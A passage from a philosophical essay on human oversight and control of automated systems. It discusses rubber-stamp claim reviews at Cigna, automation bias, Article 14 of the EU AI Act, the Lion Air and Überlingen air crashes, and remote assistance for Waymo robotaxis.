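Baum and colleagues point out that a person is responsible for an action under some descriptions of it but not others. Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. The soldier who fires whenever a bulb lights up is in a similar position, because she controls whether the weapon fires but not whom it hits.

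Herbert and the Cigna doctor both sign recommendations without knowing whether they are right, but for different reasons. Herbert fails the understanding condition because his screen leaves out information he needs. If it showed that April's postcode had put her last, and he wanted a fair result, he would probably overrule the program. The doctor fails the condition only because she doesn't look. Even if her screen showed the patient's whole file, she would still sign after 1.2 seconds unless she had a reason to read it or fewer claims to clear.

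The difference also affects blame. Herbert's ignorance excuses him, at least if he had no reason to suspect the program. The doctor's ignorance excuses her much less, because she could have opened some of the files or told her employer that she couldn't honestly sign for the rest.

Baum and colleagues conclude that companies often need a human in the loop to prevent a responsibility gap, but that having one is never enough by itself. The human must also have an explanation of the program's recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons for it. One of them, Schmidt, argues in *That wasn't me!* that recruiters who understand the moral significance of a decision, and follow the recommendation anyway, can fairly be held responsible for the decision.

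An explanation of one decision may still fail to reveal bias. The explanation could correctly cite April's lesser management experience compared with the other applicants, while the program gives experience more weight than the job justifies because that favours the kind of people the company hired before. The pattern may appear only in the totals. Suppose 100 equally qualified people from each of two groups apply, and the program recommends 30 from one group and 15 from the other. Someone who compares the totals will notice the difference, but Herbert, who sees one applicant at a time, may not.

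Recruiters are better placed to correct a program's omissions when they do more than approve its list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes recruiters at the job site Jobindex who analyse the job advertisement, assess the program's recommendations and add candidates from their own searches. Those searches can turn up a good candidate whom the program left out.

### Why a reviewer might not use her veto

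The motivation condition requires a controller to be willing to use her power for its intended purpose. Employers can weaken that willingness without taking away any formal power. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna says the directors have no incentive to refuse claims, but even if that is true, the scorecard could still have discouraged review. Each claim reached the doctor already marked for refusal, so the quickest way to clear it was to refuse it.

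A stronger example comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, whose program predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. The HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so an employee who disagreed with the program had a good reason not to say so.

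Fear of blame can have the same effect without any target. A reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the program, while one who overrules a right recommendation has only her own judgement to point to. The chance of discovery may also be unequal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Suppose, then, that a reviewer's employer discovers 5% of the wrong refusals she signs but checks every refusal she overrules, and blames her equally for each mistake it finds. (Apart from the 5%, these assumptions are invented.) Let p be the probability, in her view, that a recommended refusal is wrong. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will overrule it only when

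0.05p > 1 − p

which means that p must exceed 1/1.05, or about 95%. She will sign a refusal that she thinks is 90% likely to be wrong.

Baum and colleagues see blame as a reason to keep a person in the loop, since a reviewer who expects to be blamed for a bad decision will take more care. That works only if she is blamed for wrongly accepting the machine's recommendations as well as for wrongly rejecting them. If she is blamed only for the rejections, she will learn to agree with the machine.

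Some reviewers don't care. The harm from a bad recommendation falls on strangers, and the reviewer never hears from them unless they appeal. Indifference is hard to spot from outside because careful reviewers also sign when they think the program is right.

Of the two purposes of control, motivation matters for preventing harm but not for assigning responsibility. A driver who doesn't care whether she hits cyclists still controls her car, which is why we blame her so severely if she hits one. Likewise, an indifferent reviewer who understands the case and has time to act can fairly answer for what she signs, but she doesn't prevent any harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat causal power, knowledge and self-control as enough for moral responsibility, but also require fitting intentions for effective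 oversight.

### Testing whether a reviewer makes a difference

We can test a reviewer by asking what would have happened if the program's recommendations had taken effect without her. She improves the results when she corrects a wrong recommendation and worsens them when she overturns a right one. If all mistakes are equally serious, her net contribution is

wrong recommendations corrected − right recommendations overturned

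The table applies this to four reviewers who each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. All the figures are invented.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones overturned | Net contribution | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverses one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | −80 | 180 |
| Reads the files carefully | 60 | 20 | +40 | 60 |
| Distrusts the program | 70 | 110 | −40 | 140 |

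How often a reviewer overrules the program is a poor guide to how useful she is. The distrustful reviewer overrules it 180 times, more than twice as often as the careful one, and leaves more mistakes than she would have by approving every recommendation. So a company can't show that its staff improve decisions just by reporting how often they overrule a program.

The two reviewers with negative scores have different problems. The one who reverses at random overturns 10% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, so her decisions don't depend on whether a recommendation is wrong. The distrustful reviewer overturns 70% of the wrong ones and only about 12% of the right ones. She can tell them apart quite well, but there are nine times as many right ones, so she still overturns more right recommendations than wrong ones.

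In general, if a fraction e of the recommendations are wrong, and she overturns a fraction h of the wrong ones and f of the right ones, she improves the results only when

h × e > f × (1 − e)

With e at 10%, h must be more than nine times f. The careful reviewer meets this condition easily, since her h is 60% and her f is about 2.2%. But if the company buys a better program, which makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and she reviews exactly as before, she will correct 6 wrong recommendations and overturn 22 right ones, so her net contribution will fall to −16. If she knows that the program has improved, she should demand stronger evidence before she overrules it.

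A reviewer who scores zero on the test may still have control. If the program made no mistakes that month, even an excellent reviewer would change nothing, just as Frankfurt's driver never touches the wheel on a clear road. To find out whether she would correct mistakes, an employer could slip in some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many she catches. The employer also needs a way to know which recommendations are right, which can be hard in hiring because nobody may ever learn how a rejected applicant would have done.

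The sum should also give more weight to more serious mistakes. An insurer that wrongly pays for a vitamin test loses a few hundred dollars, whereas one that wrongly ends a patient's rehabilitation may do lasting damage. A reviewer who overturns several correct refusals for every wrong one could still be worth having if wrong refusals do far more harm than wrong payments.

### Experiments on automation bias

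Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own evidence. In a common design, people give their own answer, see the machine's, and can then change their minds.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this design with pathologists and other medical experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in the other 38, so automation bias affected about 7% of the assessments. Time pressure left that rate about the same but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The analysis of automation bias relies on descriptive statistics because, after filtering, too little data remained for the planned tests.

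The experts' 67 switches left them with nine more wrong answers than they would have had alone. This figure compares experts who have AI advice with experts who don't. The difference-making test for a reviewer instead measures what the experts add to the AI, which requires counting how often they reject its wrong advice and how often they reject its right advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task in which people answered first and then received AI advice. When the advice was wrong and contradicted their first answer, the 1,592 members of the public switched to it in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, significantly more often. People who review a machine's advice can evidently trust it too much or too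 little, and the cadets' training and experience didn't seem to help with the latter. The experiment didn't test whether people notice problems that the machine fails to flag.

Other evidence suggests that motivation matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that carried an AI label. They were less likely to correct a wrong annotation when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. A reviewer who can agree with a click but must fill in a form to disagree faces the same obstacle.

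The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier studies followed bad advice because they had no incentive to check it.

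That explanation is plausible, but experts also know more than online workers, so these studies can't separate motivation from knowledge. The explanation also offers little reassurance about Cigna. The medical directors were experts doing their own jobs, but by ProPublica's account the company had removed the incentive that usually comes with such a job, so their working conditions were rather like those of the online workers.

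### Green's objection to oversight rules

A law that requires human reviewers may do harm if they often fail, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after examining 41 policy documents. Many of these documents allow officials to use software for important decisions on condition that a person oversees it. Green found little evidence that people can do this reliably. A rule that assumes they can may therefore legitimise a flawed system, because officials can point to the person who checks it. That person may then be blamed for a mistake, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green would require institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on their oversight.

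The history of PxDx gives Green some support. A former executive who helped conceive the program told ProPublica that his team "thought it might fall into a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. A rule requiring a doctor's review did not stop Cigna from using the system for more than a decade. The rule may even have helped Cigna, since a refusal looks more respectable with a doctor's signature.

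Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Human operators have caught machines' errors in some settings, and researchers now know more about what helps operators do this. In one arrangement, the program narrows the possible answers to a set that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The program decides by itself if only one answer remains, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all the possible answers. They also don't have to check the easy cases, where their attention would probably lapse.

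The Cigna case suggests that an oversight rule can expose an empty review as well as disguise one, depending on whether a court reads the rule as requiring a signature or a decision. The patients objected to the button-pushing because their plans promised a decision by a medical director and because, they argued, California law requires a licensed doctor to make such refusals. Without any such requirement, Cigna could have let the program refuse claims openly, and a court would have had little reason to ask what the doctors did. Even so, the patients needed journalists to find out how the system worked, and most people who received a bill for a few hundred dollars would never have sued. Requiring evidence before an institution adopts a system, as Green proposes, would protect more of them than a lawsuit afterwards.

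### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks

The best-known oversight rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include programs that filter job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
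- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the article also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

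These rules cover the understanding condition well. Under them, Herbert should at least learn that his program might be biased and get help interpreting its scores, though the article doesn't require that he be given the reasons for each one. The rules also cover most of the capacity condition, since the overseer must have the skill and the power to change the outcome.

Article 14 says much less about time. It sets no minimum time per case and doesn't limit how many cases one person may handle, though one can argue that nobody oversees a system "effectively" at 1.2 seconds per case. It says almost nothing about motivation. An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still follow the program because her employer measures her speed. The article requires designers to make a veto possible, but a company could satisfy much of it with a reviewer who has strong reasons never to use the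 veto.

The article might not apply to a European insurer with a system like PxDx, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Cigna describes PxDx as simple matching of codes. But a doctor who signs off such a system's output needs as much protection from targets and time pressure as one who signs off a neural network's.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

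## Airline pilots who steer without control, and who keep control without steering

The two pilots of Lion Air flight 610 did far more than a doctor who signs refusals without reading the files, but they still lost control of their aircraft. On 29 October 2018, their Boeing 737 MAX took off from Jakarta. For about ten minutes, they worked to hold its nose up while software kept pushing it down. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

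### How the software pushed the nose down

Pilots can raise an airliner's nose by pulling back the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. They can also change the trim, usually with an electric switch, which tilts the whole stabiliser and keeps it tilted. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to handle like earlier 737s, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that automatically trims the nose down when the aircraft meets the air at a steep angle. MCAS acts only when the pilots are flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

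The final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, describes a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on the left side of the aircraft. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before, and the installation test didn't reveal that its readings were 21 degrees off. As soon as the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall. His instruments also showed a different speed and altitude from the first officer's.

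About two minutes later the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS started. In ten seconds it moved the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8. The crew then trimmed the nose up for five seconds, which brought the setting up to 4.7. Around this time the aircraft descended at up to 3,570 feet a minute and lost about 600 feet.

In this first round MCAS took away 2.3 units of trim and the pilots restored 0.9, a net loss of 1.4. Four rounds like that would have taken the trim from 6.1 to 0.5. The pilots must usually have done better later, because the early flight data described by Fortune (2018) show them repeatedly countering MCAS and keeping the aircraft in stable flight. Each time they trimmed against it, MCAS stopped temporarily. In the last 30 seconds or so they seem to have countered it less strongly. According to Fortune, they pulled on the column with up to 100 pounds of force, but the aircraft fell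 about 5,000 feet in 20 seconds.

Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had mentioned MCAS. The pilots began the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds and didn't recognise that the stabiliser was running away, a fault that has its own checklist. Eight seconds after MCAS first started, the captain ordered the flaps out again, which briefly disabled MCAS because it works only with the flaps in. He didn't know this, so he had no reason to keep them out.

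### The crew that landed the same aircraft

The previous day, another crew had flown this aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on that flight too. The crew stopped it by moving the stabiliser trim switches to "cut out", which disconnects the electric trim, and landed safely. Roger Cox, a retired American accident investigator, told Fortune that he wanted to know why one crew could cope and the next could not.

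Since the first crew succeeded, the aircraft was evidently controllable, in the sense that some pilot could control it. It doesn't follow that the second crew had control and failed to use it. They had the same switches within reach, but a pilot must also be able to tell which of her powers to use. KNKT found that the many alerts, the repeated activations of MCAS and the frequent radio calls all added to the second crew's difficulties. They also lacked useful information, because the first crew had reported some of the faults after landing but not the shaking column or their use of the cut-out switches.

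The Lion Air pilots steered their aircraft actively and still didn't control it, so active steering is not sufficient for control. Defenders of the steering view can accept this, because they hold only that steering is necessary for control. But they also claim that more steering means more control, and the two crews, like the nervous driver on the hill, count against that claim. The first crew gained more control by moving two switches than the second crew gained by trimming and pulling for ten minutes.

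### How two aircraft avoid each other

A pilot can also gain control by letting a machine decide where her aircraft should go. Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which needs no equipment on the ground. According to the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), a computer sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, works out their paths from the replies and estimates the time until the closest approach. At cruising height, it warns the pilots of a possible conflict 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the conflict remains at 35 seconds, it advises them to climb or descend.

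When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate, so one crew receives advice to climb and the other to descend. The computers normally pick directions that keep the two paths from crossing, so the lower aircraft descends. Each pilot should then switch off the autopilot and, within five seconds, begin to climb or descend, building up to 1,500 feet a minute. She still moves the controls, but she hasn't chosen the direction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a more automatic arrangement, in which the aircraft swerves to safety by itself in a split-second emergency, without the pilot steering. She normally lets it do so, but she can override it.

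A pilot who obeys such a system has not necessarily given up control to it. The BFU accepts that the pilot should make the final decision, but points out that she "has no better basis" for it than TCAS can give. At night she can't judge another aircraft's distance or relative height by eye until a few seconds before it arrives. She also doesn't know what its pilot is about to do. If two pilots each chose at random whether to climb or descend, they would choose the same direction half the time. Coordinated advice removes that risk if both pilots follow it.

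So a pilot who wants to avoid a collision will succeed more often if she obeys. Shepherd measures control by repeatable success, and by that measure obeying gives her more control over whether her aircraft collides, even though she has less say over its path.

A reviewer who signs every recommendation also defers to a machine, but the pilot can have better grounds for deferring. She knows what the system does and why its advice is better than her own guess, so she has good reason to adopt a policy of obeying it. She can also learn in advance when to make an exception, for instance if obeying would endanger the aircraft. The Cigna doctor had no evidence that the program judged a patient's needs better than she would have by reading the file.

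### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision.

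Seven seconds after the controller began telling the Tupolev crew to descend, TCAS advised them to climb and the 757 crew to descend. A spare co-pilot in the Tupolev pointed out that the system "says climb". The captain in charge replied, "He is guiding us down." The crew kept descending, and the controller repeated his instruction. The captain of the 757 followed his own TCAS advice and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

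We can estimate how far apart the aircraft would have been if either crew had acted differently. The 757 took about 12 seconds to reach the advised 1,500 feet a minute. An aircraft that did the same and held that rate until the paths crossed would climb or descend about 700 feet. The Tupolev actually descended about 1,100 feet. The table gives the approximate vertical distance between the aircraft at the crossing point, assuming their speeds and headings stayed the same.

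| What the Tupolev does | 757 stays level | 757 follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 50 feet | 700 feet |
| Follows the controller and descends | 1,100 feet | 0 feet (what happened) |
| Follows TCAS and climbs | 700 feet | 1,400 feet |

The controller's instruction would have worked if the 757 had stayed level, but he gave it only to the Tupolev and didn't know that TCAS had advised both aircraft. The Tupolev's captain trusted a person who had a general view of the traffic, which would often be sensible. In this case, though, the controller didn't know that the 757 was about to descend, while the TCAS advice to climb already allowed for it.

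It's hard to blame the captain much. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. Under international rules, pilots were to use their "best judgement". The crew had attended a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless that would be too dangerous. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the rules, now agrees.

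The 757's captain was right to obey TCAS, but he still died in the collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a pilot may be right to override the system if the other pilot is obviously doing so, but the Tupolev's disobedience wasn't obvious to the captain. TCAS advised him to descend during the last second of the controller's message to the Tupolev, and his co-pilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory. TCAS then advised him to descend faster, which narrowed the gap between the aircraft. The software could reverse its advice only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and they were descending at almost the same altitude. The captain controlled his descent but not whether he would hit the Tupolev, because the success of obeying TCAS, though it was his best policy, depended on the other crew.

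### Checking a system before relying on it

By the time the two aircraft were close, nobody could do much about the contradictory manuals or the arrangements in Zurich. Van den Hoven therefore argues that an operator's responsibility begins before she starts work. He and Santoni de Sio say she has a "meta-task responsibility" to check that the system will let her do what she ought to do, or to have someone else check. A pilot ought to avoid collisions, so she should make sure before take-off that her aircraft will let her avoid them. If she could have checked and didn't, she may be responsible for a later accident even if she could do nothing once it began.

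The duty applies to the Zurich controller too. Technicians' work on the radar system that night had switched off a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He could have read the instructions about the work, and was supposed to, but he hadn't. However, the instructions didn't explain how the work would affect his equipment, so reading them wouldn't have told him that the alert was off.

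The work had also disconnected his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him. A second Zurich controller was resting, which managers had allowed on quiet nights for years. The controller on duty presumably knew he was working alone, but he had much less power than his managers to change that practice. Skyguide, his employer, accepted criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

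Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give designers and producers a matching duty not to make the operator's check impossible or unduly difficult. Otherwise, she could do everything one can reasonably ask of her and still be prevented by the system from doing her job.

Even a very thorough captain of the Lion Air flight would probably have taken off without knowing what he most needed to know. The captain could read the maintenance log, the manual and the instruments. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the problems noted in the log, which may have been a lapse. But the log left out the shaking column and the cut-out switches, the manual left out MCAS, and the aircraft lacked a working alert for disagreement between its two angle sensors.

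Pilots can't take sensors apart or read the software before every flight. They have to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. We can fairly ask a pilot to check what she can, follow up warning signs and refuse to fly if she gets no good answer. Beyond that, her reliance on others is reasonable if she has evidence that they do their work properly. A regulator's approval of an aircraft is normally good evidence, but KNKT judged both the design and the certification of MCAS inadequate.

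Boeing could have met its side of the duty much more easily, just by describing MCAS in the manual. It could also have better tested its assumptions about pilots. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reports that the design relied on a single sensor and on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots first trimmed against MCAS about 11 seconds after it started, though they may have pulled on the column sooner. Business Insider's *The full Lion Air crash report hammers Boeing for design flaws* (2019) quotes KNKT's finding that the design "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control".

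When people rely on one another in a chain, each can easily assume that someone else has checked. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, stresses that other factors besides Boeing's design were necessary for the disaster. The tracing condition is meant to prevent such gaps in checking by requiring one person to both understand the system and answer for it.

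The meta-task duty is more useful for deciding who should answer for an accident than who was in control. A pilot who makes every reasonable check isn't to blame for a crash caused by a problem others hid from her, but her checks don't give her control of the aircraft.

### Whether the Lion Air pilots were really steering

A defender of the steering view might say that the Lion Air pilots never really steered, because MCAS overrode them, just as a child turning a toy wheel in the back seat isn't steering the car.

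But the pilots' controls did affect the aircraft. Their first five seconds of trim moved the setting by 0.9 units, and without such inputs the aircraft would have come down much sooner. The pilots were steering, just as a helmsman is steering when she struggles to hold her course in a storm.

The defender could instead say that a person steers only if her inputs will reliably take the machine where she wants it to go. In March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia after MCAS had pushed its nose down four times. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the crew found it harder, and finally impossible, to counter MCAS with either the columns or the electric trim. Under the new definition, they had then stopped steering. But this definition requires effective means, which are part of the capacity condition.

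Even this doesn't deal with most of the Lion Air flight. The pilots could have stopped MCAS with the cut-out switches, which had worked the day before, but they didn't know that they should use them. So the defender must add the understanding condition, that a person steers only if she knows enough to tell which inputs will work.

With both additions, the view is right about Lion Air, but it is no longer the simple view that a person controls a machine by actively directing it. To tell whether the pilots were steering in the new sense, an observer would need to know how MCAS worked and what the manual had left out, as well as how the pilots moved their hands.

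The additions don't help with a pilot who lets her aircraft avoid a collision automatically. She understands the system, could override it, and rightly leaves the controls alone. Someone defending the steering definition must either deny that she is in control or say that she steers by doing nothing. But if doing nothing can count as steering, "steering" is just another word for control and can't explain what control is.

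## The driverless taxi that nobody steers

A pilot whose aircraft avoids a collision by itself can still take hold of the controls. A passenger in a driverless taxi sits in the back, enters a destination and gets out when the car arrives. At least five parties could be said to control the car on the way, though none of them steers it: the passenger, the remote staff who respond to the car's queries, the company that runs the service, the engineers who designed the car, and the regulator that allows it on the road.

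### What Waymo's remote staff can do

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading paid robotaxi service in the United States. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles each week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time.

With seventy agents on duty around the clock, the total is 11,760 hours of work a week. That is less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 rides, even if the agents never paused. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, which takes half an hour at 20 mph. So the agents can't be driving the cars, except perhaps for a small part of each trip.

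That month, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who help Aurora's driverless lorries to dispatchers who advise human drivers. Ryan McNamara, replying for Waymo, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight throughout, while Waymo's agents don't watch any car continuously. An agent waits in a pool until a car sends a request, usually deals with it in seconds, and returns to the pool.

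Requests to the agent range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while it waits, usually resolves the problem before the agent replies, and can reject a path that looks unsafe. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

The agents' job doesn't include preventing collisions. When a Waymo car hit a pupil on foot in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked by itself. An agent in Michigan then called emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

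A Waymo agent comes closest to driving with a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can make the car creep forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it reaches the hard shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla told the senator that, as a last resort, its staff can take over a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

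Zoox, a rival service, wrote that its remote staff are not "in the loop" until a car sends them a request. By that description, people enter the loop many times a day, for a few seconds each time. The safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks the companies understate the remote staff's role. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that we should ask whether the car and its remote staff are acceptably safe together.

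This is hard to settle from outside because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 gave some indication of how much help Waymo's cars can need. A surge in requests overwhelmed the system, and groups of cars stood still at intersections, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once and each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all.

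### One word about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up pupils. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required traffic to wait. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

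Markey's office thinks this incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. There is also a more general reason for doubt, which is that a car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way, but when it requests an answer because its sensor data is unclear, it can't use that data to check the answer. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had the reverse problem, since they had no independent way to check the computer.

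Investigators haven't said why the agent got it wrong. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wonders whether the agent saw outdated images. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage hasty answers, but it also suspends agents from live work as soon as they make a mistake.

If the car would have waited after a "Yes", the agent controlled whether it passed the bus. She did this with one word and had no say over the car's speed or path. A defender of the steering view may count that as steering, since she directed the car by her own action. But for most of its journey, nobody directs the car this way.

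### The driver in the road traffic conventions

The law long assumed that a vehicle has a driver. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have one, and drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times. Its definition of a driver includes anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. The 1968 Vienna convention repeats the main requirements and adds that the driver must always be in a position to perform whatever manoeuvres the situation demands.

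These rules are a little weaker than the steering view because they require only the ability to steer. Frankfurt's coasting driver meets them without touching the wheel. But they share the steering view's idea that control means one person directs the vehicle with her own hands, or could do so at any moment.

States have amended the 1968 convention twice to allow for automation. From 2016 it allowed systems that influence how a vehicle drives, provided that they met international technical rules or that the driver could override them or switch them off, but there was still a driver in the car. Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. This applies only in the country whose rules the system meets.

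So the drafters kept the requirement of a driver and let a machine satisfy it. They also defined "dynamic control" as carrying out all the real-time functions needed to move a vehicle, and assigned that control to the automated system. These changes settle how a driverless car can be lawful, but not which person, if any, controls it.

The United States is a party only to the 1949 convention, so these amendments don't bind it, but its Department of Transportation has taken a similar position. Firlej and Taeihagh describe its policy document AV 3.0 as no longer assuming a human driver, although some states' laws still required human control, for instance by a safety driver. In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, exempted Zoox's robotaxis from parts of eight vehicle standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. ABC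 News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that regulators are also moving to allow robotaxis with no steering wheel and eventually no brake pedal. A passenger in such a car couldn't steer it even in an emergency.

### Does nobody control the taxi?

If control requires steering, nobody controls a Waymo car for most of a trip. More automation would also always mean less human control, since a person directs less of the driving each time software takes over another part of it.

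There are three reasons to accept this result. First, the companies talk the same way. McNamara writes that the automated system "remains in control" while an agent advises it, and Aurora, May Mobility and Zoox say much the same of theirs. Second, it requires candor from companies, which can't reassure the public by pointing to 70 people at screens if they can truthfully say only that nobody controls their cars. Third, it is plainly true in emergencies, because no human can stop the car in the second before a collision.

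The steering view doesn't distinguish driverless cars that people can correct from ones they can't. Suppose two cities each have a thousand robotaxis. In the first, the company studies every incident, can change the software on all its cars within a day, and can call them back to their depots. In the second, the company has gone bankrupt, nobody has the passwords, and the cars keep picking up passengers. Nobody steers in either city, so by the steering view people have equally little control in both. But people living in the second city would say that their taxis were out of control in a way that the first city's were not.

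Automation also doesn't necessarily reduce human control. When a driver brakes hard on a wet road, anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second, which keeps the wheels turning so that she can still steer. She directs less of the braking than she would without them, but has more control over the car. In Tempe, switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking reduced the automation without giving anyone more power to save Elaine Herzberg.

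Anti-lock brakes increase control only because they help the driver steer, but automatic emergency braking works even when the driver does nothing. If it stops the car from hitting someone she didn't see, it does what she wanted without any direction from her. Whether it adds to her control depends on how well she understands it and what she can do about its mistakes, not on how much driving she does.

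### Michon's three levels of driving

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided a driver's task into three levels. At the strategic level, the driver plans the trip, including where to go and roughly how to get there. At the tactical level, she chooses manoeuvres, such as overtaking a bus or waiting for a gap in the traffic. At the operational level, she steers, brakes and accelerates. Decisions at a higher level guide and limit those at the levels below it.

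In an ordinary car, one person does the strategic, tactical and operational work. In a Waymo, the passenger sets the main strategic goal, the software does the tactical and operational work, and a remote agent occasionally helps with a tactical choice. The 1968 convention now separates strategic functions from the rest in the same way, since its definition of dynamic control covers "operational and tactical functions" but not strategic ones.

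Michon's levels suggest a generous definition of control, in which a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations. By this definition, the passenger has some control of the taxi, because the car takes a different road if she changes her destination halfway.

Santoni de Sio and his fellow philosopher Giulio Mecacci object that Michon's definition is too weak. A passenger who wants to go to the station may understand nothing of how the car carries out her plan, and she has no influence over whether it takes her there safely or drives through a building site. If we treat her as the controller, we may think somebody is looking after the car when nobody is. They also worry about responsibility. The definition applies to software as easily as to people, since the car also responds to the software's operations, but only people can answer for the harm.

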